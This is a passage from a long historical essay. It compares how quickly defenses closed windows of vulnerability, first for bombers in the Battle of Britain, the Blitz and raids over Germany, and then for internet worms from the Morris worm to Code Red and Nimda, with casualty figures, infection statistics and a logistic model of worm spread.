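The official totals for the Battle of Britain, up to October 31, 1940, are 1,733 German aircraft and 915 British fighters lost. Later counts are higher, at about 1,900 and a little over 1,000. The difference in trained men lost was greater, because a German bomber carried four or five men and came down in enemy territory, while a British pilot who bailed out unhurt could be flying again the same day. About 540 British fighter pilots died, compared with more than 2,500 German airmen.

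British claims at the time were much higher than actual German losses. On September 15, 1940, which Britain still commemorates, the air force claimed 185 German aircraft but had shot down about 60. Both sides counted the same aircraft several times in the confusion of combat. British figures for aircraft destroyed at night are harder to check and deserve at least as much suspicion.

By day, bombers did not get through the way Baldwin had expected. Some reached their targets on most days, but according to Dowding, "shattering losses" made the Germans give up trying to force a way through with large formations. The daylight window over Britain had in effect closed by the outbreak of war, about four and a half years after the Daventry test. Germany did not attack in force until Britain had its defense, so the window never led to the harm people had feared.

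German bombers helped to destroy much of Warsaw in September 1939 and the center of Rotterdam in May 1940. Neither city had anything like Britain's system of radar and fighter control.

### The Blitz

In April 1936 Tizard correctly warned Dowding that if radar worked well by day, the Germans would come at night. The Dowding system could put a fighter within about five miles of a bomber, which was close enough for the pilot to find it by sight in daylight, but in the dark a pilot could see an aircraft only at about 1,000 feet.

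The remedy was to put a small radar in the fighter itself. A team under the physicist Edward Bowen flew its first experimental receiver in the autumn of 1936. But the same equipment also detected ships well, which drew the team away for much of the next two years. Then the war forced the researchers to move several times, and they abandoned three production designs. Airborne radar did not help bring down a bomber until July 1940.

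From September 7, 1940, the Germans bombed London almost every night, and from mid-November they attacked other industrial cities and ports as well. Douglas (1948), who replaced Dowding in November 1940, reports in *Air Operations by Fighter Command* that the defenses claimed 79 night bombers in the first two months, about one in two hundred of the sorties the British believed the Germans had flown. According to NZETC's *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force*, fighters claimed only 13 aircraft between November and February out of some 12,270 German sorties, or about one in 940.

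The raid on Coventry on November 14 is a fair example of how little the defenders could do. Some 450 bombers attacked the city for about ten hours in bright moonlight. British fighters flew about 125 sorties, but their crews saw only seven enemy aircraft and shot down none. Anti-aircraft guns probably brought down one or two bombers. HyperWar's *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, a chapter of Collier's official history, puts the dead at 554 and the seriously wounded at 865.

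The Blitz, the German night offensive, killed about 43,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, roughly half of them in London. Some British defenses reduced the toll without shooting bombers down. Technicians interfered with the radio beams that guided German bombers, and crews on the ground lit decoy fires. Of 17 such fires in March 1941, 16 had some success. Anti-aircraft guns rarely hit anything, but Dowding reports that on some nights up to 60 percent of the raiders approaching London from the south turned back after dropping their bombs in open country or on the edge of the barrage.

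Some of the other ideas failed. In January 1941 the air force released 1,252 balloons carrying explosives in the path of a raid, and about 60 bombers flew through them unharmed. Douglas also sent slow bombers to patrol over Birmingham during an attack, but they could not catch any of the many German aircraft they saw.

### Ground control and airborne radar

Douglas explains why fighters with their own radar still needed guidance from the ground. An airborne set could detect nothing farther away than the fighter's height above the ground, and never more than about three and a half miles. At 15,000 feet it reached 2.8 miles, so a controller whose information was off by five miles could leave the crew with an empty screen. The crew needed a controller who could see both the fighter and the bomber at once.

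From January 1941, new inland radar stations with rotating aerials showed controllers the bomber and the fighter on the same screen, like a moving map, so a controller could talk the fighter into position behind its target. At about the same time, the Beaufighter, a heavily armed twin-engined aircraft, replaced older ones that had been too slow to catch the bombers. HyperWar's *Analysis of British Night-Fighter Effort*, an appendix to the same history, records the effect on the twin-engined fighters, the ones that carried radar. The last column shows combats per sortie.

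| Month in 1941 | Sorties | Radar detections | Combats after a radar detection | Combats per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84 | 44 | 2 | 2 |
| February | 147 | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| March | 270 | 95 | 21 | 8 |
| April | 342 | 117 | 50 | 15 |
| May | 643 | 204 | 74 | 12 |

In January, crews turned one radar detection in 22 into a fight, and by April they did so with more than two in five. Practice probably mattered as much as the new equipment, since Douglas says that skilled controllers and radar operators were very scarce. Total claims by night fighters rose from three in January to 22 in March, 48 in April and 96 in May. Most of the May claims still came from single-engined fighters without radar, whose pilots did well on clear moonlit nights.

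The defenses overstated German losses. On the night of May 10, during the last great raid on London, they claimed 28 bombers, but the Germans lost eight in more than 500 sorties. The actual loss rate was about 1.6 percent, compared with about 5 percent according to the claims.

The raids then dwindled because Germany moved most of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. Douglas was still confident in 1948 that his fighters would soon have made the offensive impossible to continue, but HyperWar calls the contest at best a drawn battle and at worst a German victory. HyperWar's judgment fits the figures better. Even if every British claim for May were true, the Germans would have lost aircraft on only about 2.4 percent of their sorties, and Britain's own bombers kept flying for years with losses at about that rate.

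Later raids are a better test of whether the defense had caught up. Between April and June 1942, the Germans attacked Exeter, Bath and other historic towns, which were poorly defended at first. They killed 1,637 people and lost about 40 bombers. Between January and May 1944, they resumed night raids on London, killing about 1,500 people and losing more than 300 bombers from a force that began with about 500. By then the window for night bombing of Britain had closed, at least three years after the window for daylight bombing.

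### Three reversals over Germany

After the disaster near Wilhelmshaven, Britain's heavy bombers flew mainly at night. Darkness protected them but also hid their targets. In August 1941 a British official, D. M. Butt, examined bombing photographs and found that only one in three of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

American commanders thought they could bomb accurately by day without escort if enough bombers flew close together and covered one another with their machine guns. They tested this over Germany in 1943. On August 17 they sent 376 bombers to attack the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory at Regensburg, and lost 60. On October 14 they attacked Schweinfurt again with 291 bombers. They lost another 60, and 17 more were too badly damaged to fly again.

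American crews at the time had to complete 25 missions. If 16 percent of the bombers had failed to return on every mission, as in August, only about one crew in 80 would have finished. After October the Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany beyond the range of their escorts. German fighters had closed the window for daylight bombing much as Dowding's had, with radar, ground control and plenty of warning.

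The German defenders did not keep the window closed for long. From the end of 1943, American fighters with extra fuel tanks, especially the P-51 Mustang, could escort the bombers all the way to Berlin. On February 24, 1944, the Americans sent 266 bombers to Schweinfurt with escorts and lost 11, or 4 percent. Escorts did not guarantee low losses, and another force of 239 lost 33 on its way to Gotha the same day. But the escorts also hunted the German fighters, and between January and May Germany lost about as many fighter pilots as it had in service on average. Bomber losses fell because the Americans had killed most of the experienced German fighter pilots.

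At night, changes in radar shifted the advantage between bombers and defenders. German controllers guided each night fighter toward a single bomber, using precise radars with a wavelength of about 54 centimeters. British scientists realized that a strip of metal foil half as long, about 27 centimeters, would return a strong echo, as a bomber's wings did to radar with a 50-meter wavelength. A cloud of these strips, now called chaff, would fill the screen with false targets. The British had tested chaff by 1942 but held it back for more than a year because they feared that the Germans would copy it. German scientists had also discovered it, and their commanders kept it secret for the same reason.

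Britain first used chaff in a raid on Hamburg on the night of July 24, 1943, and lost 12 of the 791 bombers it sent. Three nights later another raid started a firestorm. Attacks on the city over ten days killed about 40,000 people, nearly as many as the whole Blitz.

The German defenders recovered within months. Controllers stopped guiding individual fighters and sent large numbers of them into the bomber stream, giving the crews a running commentary on its course. New airborne radars used a wavelength of more than three meters, and the short strips had little effect on them. On the night of March 30, 1944, the British lost 95 of the 795 bombers they sent to Nuremberg. They learned the new radar's wavelength only in July, when a German crew landed in England by mistake, and then they dropped longer strips.

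These percentages imply a much higher risk over a full tour of duty, which for a British bomber crew was normally 30 sorties. If the chance of loss on each sortie is p, the chance of surviving all 30 is (1 − p)^30.

| Period or raid | Share of bombers lost per sortie | Chance of surviving 30 sorties at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, first raid with chaff, July 1943 | 1.5% | 63% |
| Whole war | 2.3% | 50% |
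| Winter campaign against Berlin and other cities, 1943–44 | 5.1% | 21% |
| Nuremberg, March 1944 | 11.9% | 2% |

The formula treats every sortie as equally dangerous, though new crews died at a higher rate than experienced ones. It also doesn't account for men who survived being shot down. It still gives the right order of magnitude. About 125,000 airmen served in Britain's Bomber Command, and more than 55,000 died.

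### Did radar favor the defense?

*Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that air warfare has mostly favored the defense since the introduction of radar. According to the paper, defenders on the ground can hide more easily than aircraft, have a simpler task, and can layer many cheap weapons by height and distance. It recommends that the United States concentrate on denying its enemies the use of the sky instead of trying to control it.

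Germany had radar and excellent fighters, but Allied bombing still burned its cities and killed about 400,000 German civilians. Japan's defenses were weaker. On the night of March 9, 1945, 279 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people in a few hours, while losing 14 aircraft.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The Stimson Center defines the balance by how easily an air force can enter enemy airspace and operate there freely, compared with how easily the other side can prevent it. By that measure, the record of 1940 to 1943 supports the paper quite well. Germany failed to control the air over England by day, and the Americans failed over Germany until they had built thousands of long-range fighters. But a bomber can burn a city without control of the air if it gets there once, and even in the Nuremberg raid, with its terrible losses, seven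 bombers in eight came back.

The paper also uses the usual ratio of costs. Bombing Germany was enormously expensive for both sides, but Britain and the United States could afford it and Germany could not. The destruction of German cities therefore partly reflects the Allies' greater wealth and does not show that attacking was cheap.

Both sides are therefore partly right. After radar, attackers usually suffered heavy losses, and those no stronger than the defender usually failed. But the defenders of most large cities still couldn't keep the damage low against a stronger enemy willing to accept the losses, so the bomber kept much of the power Baldwin had attributed to it.

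### The V-2 and the nuclear missile

Heavy losses could stop a bombing campaign because air forces sent the same bombers and crews on repeated missions. In 1944 Germany began using weapons that made only one trip.

The V-1 flying bomb was a small pilotless aircraft that flew at about 400 miles an hour. The defenders could detect it with radar and catch it with fast fighters. They moved their guns to the coast and gave them better radar and shells that exploded near their target. By late August 1944, about ten weeks after the first attack, they were destroying most of the bombs that approached. On their best day they destroyed about 90 of nearly 100.

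The V-2 ballistic missile climbed out of the atmosphere and fell on its target at several times the speed of sound, about five minutes after launch. Radar could sometimes detect the launch, but fighters needed 20 minutes of warning, and no gun or aircraft could have hit a V-2 anyway. A little over a thousand landed in England from September 1944 onward and killed about 2,750 people. The Allies bombed factories and launch areas and fed the Germans false reports of where the missiles were falling. The attacks ended in March 1945, as Allied armies drove the launch crews out of range.

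The window that the V-2 opened has narrowed only for short-range ballistic missiles like it. Several countries can now shoot down many of these, though learning how took them about half a century. Against long-range missiles with nuclear warheads, no country has a defense comparable to the one Britain had against bombers in 1940. Early-warning radars and satellites may give up to half an hour's warning, but the defender must then hit many small objects moving at several miles a second. Dowding's fighters did well if they shot down one bomber in ten, but a defense against nuclear missiles must stop nearly all the warheads, because a single one can destroy the center of a city.

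The United States has deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small attack, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If each has a 55 percent chance of hitting and failures are independent, firing four at each warhead would let about 4 percent of the warheads through. At that rate, the 44 interceptors are enough for only 11 warheads, and Russia has deployed more than 1,500. The major nuclear powers have therefore relied on the threat of retaliation, as Baldwin advised in 1932.

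## The Morris worm and the years after it, 1988 to 2000

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first large internet worm. It spread to thousands of computers overnight and slowed many of them until they could do no other work. The worm surprised almost everyone, including most of the people who ran the network, whereas governments had feared the bomber for nearly twenty years before it was used on a large scale.

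### The internet of 1988

The internet was small and growing fast. It linked more than 60,000 computers on over 500 separate networks, up from about 200 computers in 1982, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The internet had perhaps half a million users, most of them researchers.

In 1988 nobody was in charge of the Internet. Each university or laboratory looked after its own machines, often through a researcher who did the job part-time and resented the hours it took. Some sites did not know who their system managers were. There was no office to call during an attack and no plan for warning other sites.

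Sites also let a user list other computers from which he could log in without a password, which was convenient for people who worked on several machines. An intruder who got into one of those machines could then move on to the rest.

### How the worm spread

The worm attacked VAX and Sun-3 computers running operating systems derived from Berkeley Unix. On many of them, the mail delivery program had a testing feature that let a remote sender run commands on the machine. On VAX machines, the worm could also get in through finger, a program for looking up a user's name and telephone number, which accepted more text than it had room for.

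The worm also guessed passwords. It tried the user's names, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly broke more than half of their passwords (Spafford 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). It could log in to other machines as the user, either with a working password or through the lists of trusted machines.

Much of this was already known. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that several people had warned Berkeley about the mail feature when it released an earlier version of its software in 1983. MIT's main campus computing project had switched the feature off, but Berkeley and Sun kept shipping systems with it on. So this part of the window had been open for about five years, and sites could have closed it at any time with a small change.

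Morris seems to have wanted only one or a few copies of the worm on each machine. When two copies on the same machine detected each other, one was supposed to quit. But one copy in seven never checked for others, possibly so that a defender could not stop the worm by running a fake copy. Even a copy that was due to quit spent a long time guessing passwords before it did, and on a busy machine the check often failed.

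Machines therefore caught the worm again and again. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts to infect it in one night. On a vulnerable machine, that many infections would have included about 32 copies that never checked for others. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting to run reached 100 on a type of machine that normally had fewer than 10. Spafford thinks the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on timing errors in the check.

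The Morris worm did most of its harm by overloading computers, which also exposed it within hours. Experts told GAO that a slightly better program could have stayed hidden for weeks while it changed files.

### The first 48 hours

The times below follow Spafford's chronology, in Eastern time.

| Hours after release | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 2, about 5 pm | The worm runs on a machine at Cornell |
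| 4 | 9 pm | Staff at Stanford discover it |
| 9.5 | November 3, 2:38 am | First public warning: "We are under attack" |
| 10.5 | 3:34 am | Anonymous warning with three steps to stop the worm |
| 13 | 5:54 am | Berkeley posts a fix for the mail program |
| 26 | 7:19 pm | Berkeley posts fixes for both programs, but they arrive garbled |
| 36 | November 4, 5 am | MIT finishes reconstructing the worm's source code |
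| 40 | 9 am | Berkeley finishes its own reconstruction |
| 48 | 5:20 pm | Berkeley posts the final fixes |
| about 136 | November 8, morning | Most machines are back on the network |

Much of the delay came from poor communication. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, sent the anonymous warning, which told sites to repair finger, about fifteen hours before Berkeley posted a fix. But many sites, including one that relayed messages for others, had shut down their mail to keep the worm out. Sudduth's warning reached MIT's main campus system on the morning of November 5, some 50 hours after he sent it. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger attack by about 8 am on November 3, but his colleagues did not read his message about it for more than 12 hours.

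Eichin and Rochlis conclude that sites that disconnected from the network hurt both themselves and their neighbors. These sites could not get the fixes, and the worm could still spread among their own machines. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and did much of the work that stopped the worm. A quick remedy was to rename the compiler, which the worm needed on every new machine. Purdue found an even simpler one, creating a directory with a particular name.

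### Six thousand machines

The usual figure for the damage, 6,000 infected computers or a tenth of the internet, comes from a television interview. On the evening of November 3, MIT officials told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and many did not explain where the result came from.

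Infection rates varied too much between sites for any one site to represent the whole network. At the research institute SRI, the worm infected between a third and a half of the more than 120 machines in one center. It tried to infect machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in twelve hours, but none of the machines was vulnerable. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the internet put the total at 1,000 to 3,000. The lower end looks doubtful because, according to a message from Stanford, the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines there. Spafford first wrote that the worm had affected less than 5 percent of the network, or under 3,000 machines, and fifteen years later gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000.

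The same Harvard researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO also reports costs of $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at Lawrence Livermore. These total $172,500, so the estimate of $100,000 must be too low unless both laboratories exaggerated greatly. Even $10 million spread over 6,000 machines would be less than $1,700 each, most of it staff time, since the worm destroyed no files. But a cost per infected machine leaves out uninfected sites that went without email for days because they or a neighboring site had disconnected from the network.

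### The flaws that remained

The worm had nearly died out by the end of the week, although monitors still recorded infection attempts in early December. Repairing the software took much longer. Sun published a fix within five days, but more than a month after the attack several other makers of Unix systems had reportedly supplied none. One maker told GAO that it would have to prepare about a dozen versions of each patch, test them all, and find customers whose names it did not always know. Sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. That may have been more than the worm cost all its victims combined, and the software makers had not paid for that damage.

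Intruders exploited the delay almost at once. In October 1988 Berkeley released a patch for a flaw in a file transfer program. In November and December, someone used that flaw to break into several sites, including Livermore and the Mitre Corporation, a defense contractor. Mitre had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders reached. Livermore had patched its Berkeley systems and was waiting for another maker to supply a patch for the rest. A Defense Department official thought the intruders had tried machine after machine until they found an unpatched one. Once inside, they created new accounts so they could return after the sites fixed the flaw.

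Some of the people who knew the worm best did not expect quick repairs. The MIT team kept its reconstructed source code private because anyone could have added a destructive line or two and released it again. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Project*, a technical report dated five weeks after the attack, also printed almost none of the code, out of concern for the "immune system" of the machines on the network. In July 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reported that the GAO had told Congress security had improved on many machines.

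The flaw in finger came from a standard routine that read text without checking its length, and a family of routines in the same library worked the same way. Programmers knew about the danger and kept using them. Spafford wrote in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) that people had written and discovered hundreds of flaws of this type since the worm. So although the window for this worm closed within days, it stayed open for similar worms.

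### CERT and the trial

On November 8, researchers and officials met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, to review the attack. Papers from the meeting, the *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, already mention a "quick response team". Within weeks of the attack, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had built the internet's first network, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT, later the CERT Coordination Center) at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates its founding to mid-November, but Spafford heard from CERT staff that the file-transfer break-in of November 29 had prompted it.

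CERT began with five people and more than 100 specialists on call. It gave people on the network a number to call and a place to report flaws, which would have saved many hours on November 3. But it could only recommend that companies write patches and that universities install them.

In June 1989, GAO doubted whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covered the worm, since no one had used the law against such a program. It was unclear, for instance, whether merely slowing a computer down "prevented" people from using it. A federal jury in Syracuse settled the matter on January 22, 1990, by finding Morris guilty. He had admitted writing the worm but said he had meant no damage. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He lost his appeal and later became a professor at MIT.

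### Why the 1990s were quiet

No worm matched Morris's for more than twelve years. *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown's study of the worm that ended this period in July 2001, says that those in between achieved only "limited spread". The best known is the WANK worm (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) of October 1989, which appeared on a NASA network for space scientists shortly before the launch of a probe that carried plutonium. The network used different communication rules from the internet's, and the worm attacked only VAX computers running the VMS operating system. It got into many of them by trying the account name as the password, an easy guess that still worked eleven months after Morris.

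Better defenses can't explain the quiet, because the flaws were still there and intruders kept using them by hand. Morris's trial is also a weak explanation. It may have frightened other students with careers to lose, but people who wrote viruses, which spread by attaching themselves to other programs, risked prosecution too. By Spafford's count, new viruses still went from about one a month in 1988 to more than ten a day in 2003.

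The size of the network matters more, at least for the early years. Suppose a worm tries 11 addresses a second, as Code Red did, chosen at random from the internet's 4.3 billion or so. With 3,000 vulnerable machines, each copy would need about 36 hours to find one, giving administrators plenty of time to react. With 360,000, roughly the number that Code Red infected in a day, it would need 18 minutes. Morris avoided the problem by having his worm read the names of other machines from files on each computer it entered. Others could have done the same, so the shortage of vulnerable machines made worms harder to write, but not impossible. By the late 1990s the internet had tens of millions of computers, so this explanation is no longer sufficient by itself.

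Variety among the machines also protected the network. Morris targeted the network's most common operating system and its two most popular types of computer, but Eichin and Rochlis point out that most machines were never in danger. Windows later made the world's computers much more alike, but for most of the 1990s a typical home Windows machine connected by telephone for short periods and ran few programs that a stranger could contact. Large numbers of similar, always-connected servers appeared only toward the end of the decade.

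Meanwhile, attackers had easier methods. A worm like Morris's needed a flaw and an exploit that worked on thousands of machines, whereas an infected email attachment only needed people to open it. The ILOVEYOU program spread around the world this way in May 2000. Spafford does not count it as a worm, because someone had to open it on each machine. If it counted, the quiet would have ended at least a year earlier. Intruders who wanted to use a particular computer had another reason to avoid worms, since the Morris worm had shown how quickly a noisy worm attracts attention.

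The separate effects of these causes are hard to measure, because in the same years the network grew, its machines became more alike, and more of its users were strangers to each other. Attackers' choice of easier methods and the shortage of similar, always-connected machines fit the record best. Neither had anything to do with patching, so defenders got little practice against fast worms in the 1990s. In January 2001, a worm called Ramen began to spread among Linux computers through a flaw in a file-transfer program, the same kind of software that had let intruders into Livermore and Mitre in 1988.

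## Code Red, Slammer and the fast worms, 2001 to 2004

The Linux worms Ramen and Lion spread in early 2001 but did little harm. That July, Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server and infected more than 359,000 computers in a day. Nimda, Slammer, Blaster, Witty and Sasser followed over the next three years. All six worms from Code Red to Sasser used flaws that the software's maker had already patched, so each window lasted until owners installed the patch. Over the same period, worms became too fast for anyone to stop after their release.

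### The patch for Code Red

In 2001 eEye Digital Security, a small American company, found a flaw in Internet Information Server (IIS), the web server that Microsoft supplied with Windows. A component that helped with searches did not check the length of the web addresses it received, the same kind of mistake that Morris had exploited in finger. Anyone who sent it a suitably overlong address could take complete control of the machine. Microsoft (2001) warned in its security bulletin that a server was vulnerable even if the search feature was not running, provided the component was present. Standard installations of Windows 2000 Server included it.

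Moore and colleagues write that eEye disclosed the flaw on June 18, 2001, and that Microsoft released a patch eight days later, but Microsoft seems to have released it the same day. An eight-day gap would have let every attacker learn of the hole before any administrator could close it. Microsoft's bulletin is dated June 18, and its revision history begins that day. *IIS Security Tip* (2001), a message to a mailing list for web developers, confirms the earlier date. In it Ryan Finley, who ran the survey site SurveyMonkey, forwards Microsoft's notice of June 18 and says he has just fixed his own servers.

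Administrators therefore had the patch 24 days before the first version of Code Red appeared and 31 days before the version that spread around the world. Those who could not install it could disconnect the faulty component from the web server. But Windows restored the connection whenever someone added or removed a system component through the control panel, so an administrator could reopen the hole without noticing.

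### A detector made of empty addresses

Moore and his colleagues at the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA) in San Diego could watch a block of about 16.8 million internet addresses, one in every 256, with almost no computers behind them. Researchers call such a block a network telescope. Nobody has a good reason to contact an empty address, so most of the traffic there comes from programs searching at random.

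Each copy of Code Red tried about 11 random addresses a second, so one of its probes reached the monitored block of addresses every 23 seconds on average. Researchers counted a machine as infected once it had sent probes to two different addresses where no computer existed. They required two because another kind of attack sends stray messages with forged return addresses, which could make an uninfected machine look infected.

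The telescope first detected the worm on July 12. The worm spread slowly because, by mistake, every copy started its random-number generator from the same value and tried the same addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly probed machines that older copies had already reached. The team rebuilt the generator, calculated which 23 addresses in its own address block the worm would try first, and found probes to exactly those 23.

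The first three machines to send such probes were not on the worm's list, so the author had presumably infected them by hand. They were in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, in the Chinese province of Guangdong. The worm put the words "Hacked by Chinese" on some websites. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2001) reports that a US government study traced the worm to a university in Guangdong. Moore and his colleagues found no evidence for or against the involvement of Chinese hackers.

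A corrected version, in which each copy searched a different list, began to spread at about 10:00 Universal Time (UTC) on July 19. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, adding over 2,000 a minute at its peak. How long the peak lasted is unknown. At 16:30 the university blocked the traffic to the telescope to relieve congestion on its own network, and the team reconstructed the rest of the day from sampled records.

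At midnight UTC Code Red stopped spreading, as programmed, and began flooding the White House website with traffic. It targeted the site's numerical address instead of its name, so the flood was easy to avoid. Moore and Shannon (2001) concluded in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that the internet had "dodged a bullet". Code Red deleted nothing and stayed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it. But its probes crashed printers, routers and modems that had small web servers built in, and it infected windowsupdate.microsoft.com, a site that distributed Microsoft's patches.

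Restarting a machine removed Code Red but not the flaw it exploited. With 359,000 copies each trying 11 addresses a second, every internet address would have received a probe about every 18 minutes. Many machines caught the worm again while their owners were installing the patch.

### How a random worm grows

The mathematics of such an outbreak is the same as for a simple epidemic. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far. K is the number of new victims each copy finds per hour at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine it reaches is still clean. Later, a fraction *a* of the vulnerable machines it reaches already have the worm, so each copy finds only K(1 − a) new victims an hour. The share therefore grows at the rate

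$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1 - a)$$

and the solution is the logistic curve

$$a(t) = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1 + e^{K(t-T)}}$$

where T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Moore and his colleagues fitted this curve to the outbreak of July 19 with 360,000 vulnerable machines, K = 1.6 an hour and T = 16, or 16:00 UTC. The table works out the curve for several times of day.

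| Time (UTC) | Share infected | Machines infected | New infections per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0.007% | 24 | fewer than 1 |
| 12:00 | 0.17% | 600 | 16 |
| 14:00 | 3.9% | 14,000 | 360 |
| 16:00 | 50% | 180,000 | 2,400 |
| 18:00 | 96% | 346,000 | 360 |
| 20:00 | 99.8% | 359,000 | 16 |

The calculated peak of 2,400 a minute is close to the 2,000 or more the team observed. The table also shows why a worm is hard to catch early. At noon the worm had reached one in 600 vulnerable machines, and an administrator who first noticed it at 14:00 had two hours before it reached half.

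Early in the outbreak, *a* is close to e^(K(t−T)), which doubles every ln 2 / K hours, or 26 minutes with K = 1.6. But *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. The difference probably comes from an arithmetic mistake. If each copy finds 1.6 new victims an hour, it needs 60/1.6 = 37.5 minutes on average to find one. This would be the doubling time only if each copy waited for all the others to find a victim before looking for its next one. New copies begin searching at once, so the number grows continuously and 26 minutes is the better figure.

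The fitted rate is harder to explain. At 11 probes a second, a copy should have found about 3.3 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines an hour, twice that rate. Perhaps the average copy was slower than the ones the team timed, or many vulnerable machines were switched off for part of the day. The model leaves out such details. It also ignores repairs made during the outbreak, which Moore and his colleagues name as one reason the real curve fell below the model toward the end.

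Patching some machines also slows a randomly searching worm's spread to unpatched ones, because K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If half of the owners had installed the patch before July 19, K would have been 0.8 and the doubling time 52 minutes. Starting from the same 24 machines at 10:00, the worm would have reached half of the vulnerable machines at about 21:10 instead of 16:00.

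### Who installed the patch

Code Red's program allowed it to spread again from August 1, and computers with wrong clocks had kept spreading it until then. News reports had warned of its return for days. By midnight on August 1, CAIDA had counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 23 percent fewer than in July.

From July 24, the CAIDA team also checked 10,000 of the original victims a day, chosen at random, to see whether their owners had installed the patch. The patched share rose by about 1.5 percent a day in the last week of July, when news coverage was heaviest, but was still only 32 percent when the worm returned. It then rose to 64 percent, so many owners evidently acted only after a second infection.

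Staniford and colleagues estimated the repairs differently, by fitting the growth curve to the traffic that reached one site. They found K = 1.8 for July 19 but only 0.7 for August 1, which would mean that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen by about 60 percent. This is hard to reconcile with a survey showing 32 percent patched or a count only 23 percent lower. Some internet providers had begun to block web traffic to their customers, which would slow the worm even if no one patched. The survey is the most direct evidence, but many addresses did not answer, and some of these may have belonged to owners who had switched the web server off.

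At face value, the survey shows that the patched share of these machines passed 50 percent in the first half of August, six to eight weeks after the patch was released. But every machine in the sample had caught the worm on July 19, so the survey left out everyone who had installed the patch in the first month. Staniford and colleagues give a count of 12.6 million web servers on the internet, about 26 percent of them running IIS. By that rough measure, the worm infected about one Microsoft web server in nine, and the window may have been nearly closed for professionally run websites when it arrived.

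Moore and his colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were desktop computers whose users did not know Windows was running a web server. Among the infected machines that CAIDA could classify in August, home connections far outnumbered websites. The number of active copies also rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, when office workers shut down their computers, whereas a real web server stays on all night. Repair rates differed widely by country. By August 14, owners had patched 66 percent of the British machines and 60 percent of the American ones, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. The team blamed poor communication with countries where people did not speak English.

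Two more worms took advantage of the slow repairs. Code Red II, which appeared on August 4, shared only its name and its target with Code Red. It tried addresses near its own seven times out of eight, which helped it spread inside an organization once it was past the outer defenses. It also installed a backdoor, a hidden way in for later intruders. Installing the patch and restarting did not remove the backdoor, so GAO advised owners to erase the hard drive and reinstall everything.

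Nimda appeared on September 18, 2001, and spread in at least five ways. It broke into Microsoft web servers through a flaw that had been patched eleven months earlier. It sent itself by email, copied itself to shared folders, and added code to web pages to infect visitors. It also used the backdoors that Code Red II had left, so a server could still be infected if its owner had fixed the flaw Code Red II used but not removed the backdoor. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nimda's probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. By early 2002 the laboratory had logged Code Red attacks from 139,000 addresses, Code Red II attacks from 125,000 and Nimda attacks from 63,000. About 1,000 addresses had sent all three.

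### The warning of 2002

In a paper presented at a security conference in August 2002, Staniford and colleagues described Code Red as inefficient and explained how a better-designed worm could spread before anyone had time to respond.

Code Red took about a day to spread, and its slow start took up most of that time, as the table shows. An attacker could skip this stage by preparing a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely victims in advance. The worm would give half of the list to the first machine it infected, and each new copy would split its share in the same way, so the worm would get through the whole list in seconds. The copies could also divide the remaining addresses among themselves, which would waste fewer probes than searching at random. "How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" (2002) simulated a worm with both improvements and a rate of 100 probes a second, and it infected nearly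 all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. The paper also calculated that a worm with a complete list of the internet's web servers could finish in less than 30 seconds.

They also considered a slow worm that would hide in ordinary traffic, for example by spreading between users of the file-sharing program KaZaA as they exchanged files. In one month, 5,800 KaZaA computers at a single university connected to about nine million outside addresses. A worm that infected all 5,800 computers could have reached most of those addresses without sending any suspicious probes.

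"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" proposed a public institution modeled on the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It would detect outbreaks, analyze worms quickly, and distribute instructions for blocking them. At the time, experts identified new worms mainly through discussion on a few mailing lists, which took hours. The paper acknowledged that no institution that relied on people would be quick enough against the fastest worms. Defenders would need sensors and filters that acted automatically, and it was far from clear who should control these or pay for the harm if they blocked the wrong traffic.

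### Slammer

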